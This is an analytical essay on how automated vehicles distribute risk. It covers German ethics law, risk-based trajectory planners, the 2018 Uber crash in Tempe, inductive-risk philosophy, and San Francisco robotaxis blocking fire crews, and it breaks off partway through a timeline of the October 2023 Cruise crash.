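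It is also unclear whether the car may consider how many people it would hit. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, and the duty to reduce harm suggests that the car should hit one person rather than two. The commission's ban on offsetting victims weighs against this, but parliament left that ban out of section 1e. It also left out the commission's protection for people who had no part in creating the risk. A manufacturer could therefore argue that section 1e lets a car favour its passenger over a pedestrian, since being a passenger is not a characteristic like age or sex. The surveys suggest that buyers' interests conflict with their moral views on this question.

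Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, adds that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. The ban on using personal characteristics therefore forbids something cars could hardly do anyway. Unequal treatment is more likely to come from the sensors and training data. Children are smaller and harder to detect, and a dataset may contain too few people from some groups. To find and correct these differences, engineers have to label people by group and compare results across groups. A company that removed every reference to personal characteristics, thinking this was the safest way to comply, could end up with a car that detects children less reliably and no data to reveal it.

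Hölzer answers the dilemma by arguing that a car should brake by default, not swerve. He points to UN Regulation 157, which covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only if this is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. The manoeuvre must also not cause a collision with someone else in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. Braking is a sensible default because it makes a crash less severe and is easier to predict than swerving. But it still distributes harm, since the child who ran out from behind the van bears most of the remaining risk and the cyclist in the next lane bears very little.

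### Rare dilemmas and ordinary driving

Some researchers think these dilemmas are too rare and artificial to guide design. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that a dilemma requires a car that can no longer avoid a crash but can still control whom it hits, which is an unusual combination. He wanted ethicists to study mundane situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing. Nyholm and Smids objected in 2016 that people in the trolley problem know what will happen, whereas a car's designers work with probabilities. De Freitas and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing the dilemmas with practical tests of common sense.

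Rarity alone does not settle the matter because, as Bonnefon and colleagues noted in their survey paper, even unlikely events will happen once millions of driverless cars are on the road. Companies may have another reason to call the problem unrealistic. According to Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, a Mercedes-Benz executive announced in 2016 that its cars would put passengers' lives first, and other companies may have learned from the reaction to keep quiet. That motive is the blogger's suspicion and is not documented, but it fits the survey results.

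Himmelreich and the other critics are more convincing about the form of the dilemma. A car will almost never be able to predict with certainty that it must kill either one person or five, but it will often be able to calculate that one path is slightly riskier for a cyclist and another slightly riskier for its passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan made this point in a 2019 reply addressed to engineers. They compared a car's driving style to a bull bar, a metal frame that protects the front of a vehicle. Someone who fits a bull bar doesn't choose a victim, but over many collisions it increases the harm to pedestrians.

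The trolley comparison also fails in a way that makes the ethical problem more common. A trolley stays on its track unless somebody acts. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, point out that a driverless car has no such default, because its software computes every path it might take. It can't leave the distribution of risk to chance, even on a street that looks empty. Chen and colleagues credit Patrick Lin with a similar observation in 2016, that how hard a car brakes, how far back it follows and how it passes a cyclist are all moral choices about risk.

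The following numbers are invented. A car regularly passes between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. Engineers find that if it drives 30 cm further to the right, it hits the lorry less often but the cyclist more often. To keep the sums simple, assume the lorry driver is never hurt.

| Serious injuries per 10 million passes (invented) | Original position | 30 cm closer to the cyclist |
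|---|---|---|
| People in the car | 6 | 2 |
| Cyclists | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

The total falls by a fifth, so the change passes a test of total risk. It would also pass a comparison with human drivers if they caused 12 injuries over the same number of passes. But the risk to cyclists has risen by half, and all the benefit has gone to the people in the car, who chose to travel in it. To notice the problem, someone has to separate the figures by group and then ask whether the cyclists can reasonably be expected to accept the change.

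Section 1e does not clearly forbid the new position. The car has reduced harm overall, nobody has weighed age or sex, and the rules on choosing between lives apply only when danger to someone is unavoidable. The ordinance requires the car to weigh the risks to everyone but does not forbid raising a cyclist's risk. The authority that approves the car's operating area must also check that the car does not endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does. Two extra injuries in 10 million passes would probably not count as considerable.

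### Planning software that distributes risk

Engineers have tried to write fairness into the software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk of each path to every road user. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimate is based on US crash data and depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or sex.

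The planner then compares the paths using five principles:

- **Overall risk:** make the average risk to all road users as low as possible.
- **Equality:** make the differences between their risks as small as possible.
- **Worst-off:** make the greatest possible harm to anyone as small as possible, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give somewhat less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.
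- **Maximum acceptable risk:** reject any path above a set limit unless every available path exceeds it.

The car takes the path with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress towards its destination, and repeats the calculation a moment later. If every path exceeds the risk limit or leads to a collision, the planner chooses by risk alone.

In the invented example, the weights determine whether the car moves closer to the cyclist. Moving reduces the average risk from 5 to 4 but increases the difference between the two groups from 2 to 4. The example assumes that the worst possible injury is the same in both positions and that nobody is at fault. The car takes the position with the lower weighted total. If overall risk and equality have equal weight, the total is 5 + 2 = 7 for the original position and 4 + 4 = 8 for the new one, so the car stays where it is. If overall risk has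 three times the weight of equality, the totals are 15 + 2 = 17 and 12 + 4 = 16, so the car moves. A limit of five injuries to cyclists per 10 million passes would rule out the new position whatever the weights.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly lower risks. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both planners, which the researchers attributed partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes.

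The simulations could not test the responsibility principle, because the other road users did not react to the car. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights for the experiment and left the final weights to "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users". The Technical University of Munich announced plans to try the software on the street with a research vehicle (TUM, 2023). The planner shows that engineers can write these principles as code. Ethicists still need to provide more than a list of principles, since two cars could follow the same five with different weights and treat a cyclist differently.

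Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the list itself in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that some may directly oppose each other. The cyclist example supports the second objection, because the best position for overall risk differs from the best position for equality. The principles can still be useful when they conflict, but somebody has to justify the weights used to resolve the conflict.

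Tolksdorf and colleagues criticised the earlier planner for a different reason. It estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has room to pull in, while that driver doesn't know it is there. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving. When the planner balanced both points of view, the risk to the car was between 7.5% and 8.7% higher than when it considered only the car's, and the risk to each of the other road users was between 8.4% and 22.3% lower. Total risk was highest when the planner ignored the car's point of view, because this put too much risk on the car.

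These results are encouraging because a small loss for the car brought a larger benefit to others. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models that predict it are still at an early stage, and the simulated traffic again did not react to the car. Their planner also averages the risk over all other road users, so it could put one cyclist at greater risk if enough nearby drivers became safer. A test of total risk has the same weakness. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) starts instead from the reasons of the people affected, who may differ over safety, legality, efficiency and social norms. This makes their disagreement visible, but the car can still take only one path.

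### What parliament kept and what it dropped

Having ethicists propose a rule and lawmakers enact it worked well for the ban on considering personal characteristics. The commission had no product to launch, and within four years parliament had made its answer binding on every manufacturer. Companies might have reached a different answer if they had relied on surveys in which people favoured the young and the rich.

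Parliament dropped or blurred the harder parts. Section 1e contains neither the ban on offsetting victims nor the protection for people who took no part in creating the risk. The commission's view that nobody can standardise true dilemmas was a good reason not to write a rule for every crash, but it does not justify saying so little about ordinary driving, where engineers can measure small changes in risk that recur millions of times. Lawmakers also had available the 2020 advice of a European Commission expert group, cited by Geisslinger and colleagues, which treated dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users.

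The checks before approval are mostly technical. A manufacturer declares that its car meets the requirements, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority examines the car's safety concept, operating manual and functional description. Section 3 of the ordinance gives the federal IT security office a role in cybersecurity and leaves data protection to the data protection authorities, but it assigns nobody to review the ethical choices in how a car weighs risks. Once the cars are on the market, the Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, so it could find out how a car is programmed to treat cyclists, but it would still need a standard for judging that treatment.

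Separation only partly explains the light check, because the government also had industrial reasons for it. In the Bundestag bill, the government warned that further delay would endanger Germany's leading position in automated driving. To avoid slowing the technology down, it also temporarily accepted a manufacturer's declaration where the authority could not yet check a technical requirement. A joint team of ethicists and engineers would have faced the same pressure.

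The cyclist's extra risk is different because a competent specialist in any one field could miss it. The engineer sees a lower total risk, the lawyer finds no clear breach, and the ethicist, who may well object to shifting risk onto cyclists, never learns that a 30 cm change has this effect. There is no evidence here that an approved car in Germany drives this way, but if one did, the approval procedure would not require anyone to show the engineer's figures to the ethicist.

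## The Uber test car death in Tempe, 2018

A car's software has to recognise that somebody is there before it can distribute risk among road users. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car failed to do this in time and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test car. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

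The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the fullest account of the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them.

### The last six seconds

The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry road with working street lights. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. From then on, the system repeatedly changed its classification of her.

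| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
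| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

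The system never predicted that Herzberg would cross the road. To detect sideways movement, software has to compare several of an object's positions, but Uber's system discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, as it did repeatedly with Herzberg. When it kept one classification long enough to predict movement, it predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

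Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. By default, the system did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, and it could predict such a crossing only if it tracked someone continuously as a pedestrian. Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to cars where she crossed, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. Uber knew that people crossed there illegally. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

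### A second's delay before braking

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert her when the delay began.

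After the delay, the car would brake up to these limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

The NTSB's final report shows that the car could brake under computer control in some emergencies, but not in this one. Early news reports described a simpler design. KQED quoted the NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber said that the car did no emergency braking under computer control, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

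The limit on how abruptly the car could brake probably mattered at least as much as the one-second delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests that a car that started braking without the delay, 1.2 seconds before impact, but stayed within both limits would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let the braking increase four times as fast. With that change, the same car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

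Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. Needless braking also endangers the drivers behind. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's figures do not show how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

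Passenger comfort may also have played a role. Streetsblog (2018) cited the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that cautious software makes rides safer but less comfortable, and reported that Uber was rushing to meet an internal goal. It also reported that two anonymous Uber sources claimed the company had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. However, Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so the car had no passengers to benefit from a smoother ride on the night of the crash.

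### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on inductive risk

Inductive risk is the philosophical term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence. Uber's delay reduced needless stops but slowed the car's reactions to real people. Any threshold for detecting pedestrians involves a similar trade-off between errors.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but they can never fully verify one. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgements in their scientific work as well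 as in their lives as citizens.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let whoever has to act decide what to do. For example, if a polio vaccine might still contain live virus, the same probability that it is safe might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. The scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis who will receive the vaccine, and so cannot choose one threshold that suits every use, but can report a probability that everyone can use.

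Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. That doesn't follow, because being 80% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but repairs it to defend his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

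Heather Douglas took the argument in a different direction in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists face inductive risk long before they accept a final hypothesis, including when they choose methods and describe their data. In one of her examples, three groups examined liver slides from rats that researchers had exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. The groups reached different results because they used different standards for a cancerous lesion. A strict standard would miss some real cancers and make dioxin look less dangerous, while a loose one would count harmless lesions and make it look more dangerous. Such choices may therefore affect any probability later calculated from the data. Douglas told MSUToday that scientists writing about dioxin often justified these choices by their concern about too much or too little regulation.

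### Why a car cannot just report a probability

Jeffrey's division of labour needs somebody to receive the probability and decide what to do. In Tempe, the car had 1.2 seconds after it detected the emergency, and doing nothing was also a decision. Jeffrey saw that acting can force such a choice. He contrasted betting on whether ice is thick enough with skating on it, since a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way".

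Uber's design was meant to let the operator judge the hazard during the delay and decide what to do, but the system did not show her how probable the hazard was. She was looking down, and the alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Unlike the skater, a car can slow down a little when it has not identified what is ahead, which gives it more time to do so. Uber's car could have started slowing when it first detected an unknown object. Someone would still have to decide how much the car should slow down and for which objects, because a car that slowed for every plastic bag would hold up traffic.

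A better defence of Jeffrey moves the decision to the design stage. Engineers could measure how many false and missed alarms each threshold produces and give the figures to a manager, regulator or public body, who would choose the threshold. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what they would have to decide.

Suppose a fleet meets 20 real hazards over a million miles. A cautious setting brakes hard when the probability of a collision reaches 0.1%, and a relaxed one does so only at 1%. The cautious setting causes 1,000 needless stops and misses one hazard, while the relaxed one causes 100 and misses four. If each needless stop counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm of a setting is the number of needless stops plus the harm of missing one hazard times the number missed.

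| Expected cost per million miles (invented) | Cautious: brake at 0.1% | Relaxed: brake at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a needless stop | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 100 + 400 = 500 |
| A missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 | 100 + 4,000 = 4,100 |

The relaxed setting is better if a missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and the cautious setting is better if it is 1,000 times as bad. The two are equally good at 300 times. More test driving would give better estimates of the errors, but it would not settle whether the right weight is 100 or 1,000.

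The weight also determines the ideal threshold. If a missed hazard is *w* times as bad as a needless stop and the probability of a collision is *p*, the expected harm is *p* × *w* from not braking and 1 − *p* from braking. The car should therefore brake when *p* is greater than 1/(*w* + 1), which is about 1% for a weight of 100 and about 0.1% for a weight of 1,000. An engineer who picks a threshold of 1% has implicitly chosen a weight of about 100. Like a test of total risk, a single weight also doesn't show who gets hurt, which here is mainly people in traffic when the car stops needlessly and pedestrians when it misses a hazard.

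This arrangement preserves much of what Jeffrey wanted, because the engineers supply the figures and someone with more authority decides how to weigh them. Douglas's argument shows how it can still go wrong. Uber's designers had left most crossings like Herzberg's out of the paths the system considered, and the system discarded the positions that would have revealed her movement. The problem was therefore not only that it demanded too much certainty that she was about to cross. A public body choosing a threshold from that system's probabilities would have relied on numbers that were already wrong for people in her position.

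The trade-off between the two kinds of error can also change. After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at 45 mph. A slower car or a better detector can reduce both kinds of error, and engineers should try that before asking anyone to choose between them.

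### Three verdicts on the crash

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, decided whether to prosecute the company. Polk (2019) gave her decision in a one-page letter, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty four years later, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported.

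| | Verdict on the operator | Verdict on Uber | Verdict on the braking design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polk, March 2019 | Referred back for further investigation | "No basis for criminal liability" | None |
| NTSB, November 2019 | Her failure to monitor the road and the system was the probable cause | Poor risk assessment and oversight contributed | Refusing to brake when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk |
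| Criminal court, July 2023 | Guilty of endangerment; three years' supervised probation | Not on trial | None |

The evidence against Vasquez was strong. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent it. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone. They also blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee.

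Prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. At her sentencing, the prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had employed her to do that, but people are bad at it. The NTSB cited research showing that the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its human monitor is to notice when it fails. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

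Polk gave no reasons for clearing Uber. She recommended that an expert examine the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and didn't mention the software. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, and so avoided a trial of their claims.

The NTSB came closest to judging the threshold. It wrote that briefly suppressing the car's response "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a system under development will make errors, but objected that the delay, combined with a design that did not brake just to make a crash less severe, had removed layers of protection. The website Visual Expert complained that the agency had left the driving system out of its list of contributing factors. That is true of the formal statement of cause, which mentions Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" but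 not the braking design. The agency's findings do mention the design, but the NTSB does not assign blame and could only recommend that Uber finish setting up a proper safety management system.

Nobody therefore had to justify the threshold in court or face a penalty for it. Lawyers and philosophers call this a liability or responsibility gap. Vasquez was held responsible for failing to catch the car's mistake, and Uber corrected the design, but nobody ruled on whether testing it on people like Herzberg had been acceptable.

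### How much separation explains

Most of what went wrong in Tempe was poor safety engineering. Uber's automated driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. The division filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and any competent safety engineer would have asked what the car would do about jaywalkers there.

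Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash, which suggests they could have done so before it.

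Uber removed the second operator partly for business reasons. Until autumn 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which also let it run more cars. The NTSB used ordinary safety reasoning to find that this change had removed a layer of protection, though an ethicist might also have objected to it.

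Separation is a more plausible explanation for the braking thresholds. An engineer could defend the braking delay as a sensible response to an unreliable detector without noticing that it shifted risk from people in vehicles to pedestrians. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test and gained nothing from a smoother drive. But the public evidence does not show whether anyone at Uber discussed that shift, so commercial pressure may explain the settings instead.

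The law did not require anyone to check whether the tests were safe, either. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with a person inside. Federal safety rules did not require the Volvo's automatic braking, so Uber could switch it off without breaking them. NHTSA invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but it did not require these assessments or publish evaluations of them. In Tempe, the technical assessment was weak, and there was hardly any legal or ethical assessment to separate it from.

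## Robotaxis that stop for safety: blocked fire engines and the Cruise dragging

Five years after Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg because it did not brake in time, robotaxis in San Francisco were causing trouble by stopping, which engineers had designed as a safety measure. Some stopped in front of fire engines. In October 2023, one run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise stopped with a pedestrian underneath it, then dragged her down the street as it tried to pull over, which engineers had also designed as a safety measure.

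### The minimal risk condition

A robotaxi has no human driver, so its software needs a fallback for when it cannot or should not continue. The usual fallback is to try to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International, an engineering association, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

Stopping is a sensible default because a stationary car can't run into anyone, and driving on with failed sensors adds to the danger. Where the car stops depends on what it can still do. After the October crash, Cruise (2024) published two outside reports, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical cause and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent's report includes the five-level scale on which Cruise ranked faults by severity. At level three, the car would pull over to a safe place at the side of the road.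 At level four, it would slow gradually while steering clear of intersections and other high-risk places. At level five, it would stop quickly in its lane.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk remaining in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense. The term's definition is about crashes, and a stopped car can hurt people in other ways.

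Suppose a robotaxi reaches a street with hoses and tape across it, and its software can't tell whether there is room to pass. In this invented example, driving on has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a minor scrape, while stopping has no chance of a scrape but a one-in-20 chance of delaying an ambulance by five minutes. An assessor who counts only crashes will always choose stopping, but one who also counts harm to patients might prefer to risk the scrape, or ask the engineers for a car that can turn round and leave.

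### Fire crews and driverless cars in San Francisco

In 2023, Cruise and Waymo were running hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco, some with a human safety driver and some without. Both companies wanted permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, held a hearing on 7 August about how the cars behaved around emergency crews, and ruled on the companies' requests three days later.

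Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson, her deputy Darius Luttropp and colleagues (2023) presented the city's evidence in *CPUC Status Conference*. The city knew of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless operations began, and the fire department had logged about 50 written reports that year of cars interfering with its work. Kerr (2023), in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*, counted 55 over six months, and Nicholson said five had happened in the past week. According to Mission Local (2023), crews had written most of the reports since May, when the companies began to expand. In June the department began filing them as "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports instead of "Unusual Occurrence" reports. Strong Towns' *San Francisco's "Robo-Taxis" Are Causing More Than Headaches* gives a higher count of more than 70, but it goes back to May 2022,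 so it doesn't by itself show an increase.

Some of these cars had stopped in front of crews on their way to an emergency, or outside a fire station. Others drove through emergency tape or came too close to firefighters and their equipment. Kerr describes a Waymo car that crept towards a hose firefighters had just filled with water. Police got the car into park and waited for the company to collect it. The minimal risk condition explains only the cars that stopped. The rest needed better detection of tape, cones and hoses, which is an ordinary engineering problem.

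A stopped robotaxi is also harder to clear than a stopped car with a driver. A firefighter can shout or wave at a driver, but to move a robotaxi they have to reach remote staff, who can advise the car but do not steer it. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation to the county transportation authority, records a firefighter telling a robotaxi's remote staff that their voice was too quiet, then asking, "Can you move your vehicle out of the way?" When the companies reviewed a sample of incidents, both cited errors by their remote advisers.

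Nobody has definitively shown that one of these obstructions injured or killed anyone. This would be hard to prove, because an investigator would have to know how a fire or a heart attack would have gone without the delay. Nicholson and colleagues noted that a fire can double in size in a minute. At that rate, a three-minute delay could leave a crew with a fire eight times as large, but few fires grow so steadily. The delays were also poorly recorded. The companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or how often this held up emergency crews, and Cruise had redacted the timings in its public filings. The city's own records showed stoppages lasting from minutes to hours.

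The companies replied that driverless cars were safer for passengers than human-driven ones and that none of the incidents had injured a passenger (Connecticut Public, 2023). That may well have been true, but when a car blocks a street, the person waiting for the ambulance is in much more danger than the passenger. Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters to deal with its cars. The city answered that this training did not address the current problems, and that the cars and the remote advisers needed training more than the firefighters did.

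A better defence is that human drivers block fire engines too. The fire department's count has no comparable figure for human drivers, and without knowing how far the robotaxis had driven each month, nobody could say whether they were worse per mile. The companies held much of this missing data. The count was still good evidence of a new kind of problem, though weak evidence of how large it was compared with the one human drivers cause.

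### The permits of August 2023

On 10 August the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to approve both applications (Fortune, 2023). According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), staff checked that Waymo's application was complete and that its Passenger Safety Plan was reasonable. The plan had to describe how Waymo would protect passengers, including disabled passengers, and how it would respond to hostile people inside or outside the car. It did not have to cover keeping out of the way of fire crews.

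San Francisco had protested, asking that the service expand in steps and that the companies report unplanned stops publicly. The commission's staff ruled the protest improper and treated it as a comment, because a protest may not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections. Waymo had similarly argued that new facts such as unplanned stops did not belong in this kind of application, and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was responsible for vehicle safety.

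Waymo also argued that cities could deal with violations through ordinary traffic enforcement. California law requires drivers to give way to an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on, and a human driver who doesn't pays a $490 fine and gets a point on their licence. But in October, SFCTA's presentation still listed the ability to issue moving violations among the things San Francisco wanted. The rule applied to robotaxis too, but the city had no good way to impose the usual penalty on them.

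The commission had heard from the fire department. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), the commission said in its resolution that it remained concerned about "potential risks, known and unknown". It left those risks to later rulemaking and kept the power to suspend a permit. It also had reasons to approve Waymo's application, which had attracted 38 letters of support, many from organisations for disabled or older people who hoped the service would help them get around.

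A week after the vote, a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light. The robotaxi's passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe. Another Cruise car collided with a vehicle the same night. At the DMV's request, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, as KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reported. The DMV sought this cut after two collisions in one night, while another state agency had approved an expansion despite about 50 reports of interference. The agencies had different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it fits SFCTA's complaint that state and federal data collection left out incidents without a crash.

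Engineers could have found this hazard under the existing definition of harm by asking who else needed the street. Burns and heart damage are physical injuries, which even ISO 26262 counts as harm. The hazard was easy to miss because a robotaxi can block a fire engine without malfunctioning or hitting anyone, and the victim may be several streets away. ISO 21448 covers designs that cause harm without a malfunction, but engineers who use it generally look for crashes.

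The division between agencies did more damage. The CPUC assessed the passenger service and the DMV assessed the vehicle, while the city, which ran the fire service, had no say over permits. The fire chief had described the problem to the commission in person, so it was not hidden, but her warning could not stop the expansion unless someone else chose to act on it. The law governing the commission refers to "carrier and public safety", so the commission had grounds to set conditions that summer, and waiting was partly its choice.

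Remedies followed fairly quickly. By October the city's emergency department was sending the companies electronic notices of active fires that specified how far away to stay, and both companies reported improving their software. The city thought it was too early to know whether these measures would work. But warning cars away from a fire required no advance in ethics or machine vision, and the companies could have arranged it before they launched.

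### Many cars stopping at once

SFCTA also pointed out in its presentation that every car in a robotaxi fleet has, in effect, the same driver, so a situation that makes one car stop may make them all stop. This had already happened on 11 August 2023, the day after the vote, when a group of Cruise cars stopped in the city's North Beach district. SFCTA warned that the same could happen during a disaster if a power cut put out traffic lights or if the cars lost the mobile network that connects them to their remote staff.

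In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and that the requests had arrived faster than staff could answer them. An assessor who studied a single car would probably have approved this, because requesting confirmation is prudent for one car at one broken light. The danger appears only when hundreds of cars send requests at once and an ambulance needs the road.

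Regulators have still not settled the matter. In July 2026, nearly three years after the San Francisco hearing, NHTSA was pressing developers to stop their cars from blocking ambulances. A letter from the CPUC (2026) shows that Waymo's expansion into more of California was still going through the commission in August 2026, as an updated Passenger Safety Plan. Although the plan's name mentions only passengers, people outside the car can at least be heard, since the letter's attachment discusses stakeholders' responses.

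### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. When the light turned green, both set off across the intersection. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The main events below come from Koopman's timeline, which combines those in the two outside reports.

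| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk, in the robotaxi's lane | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She walks out of the robotaxi's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first | 17.6 mph |
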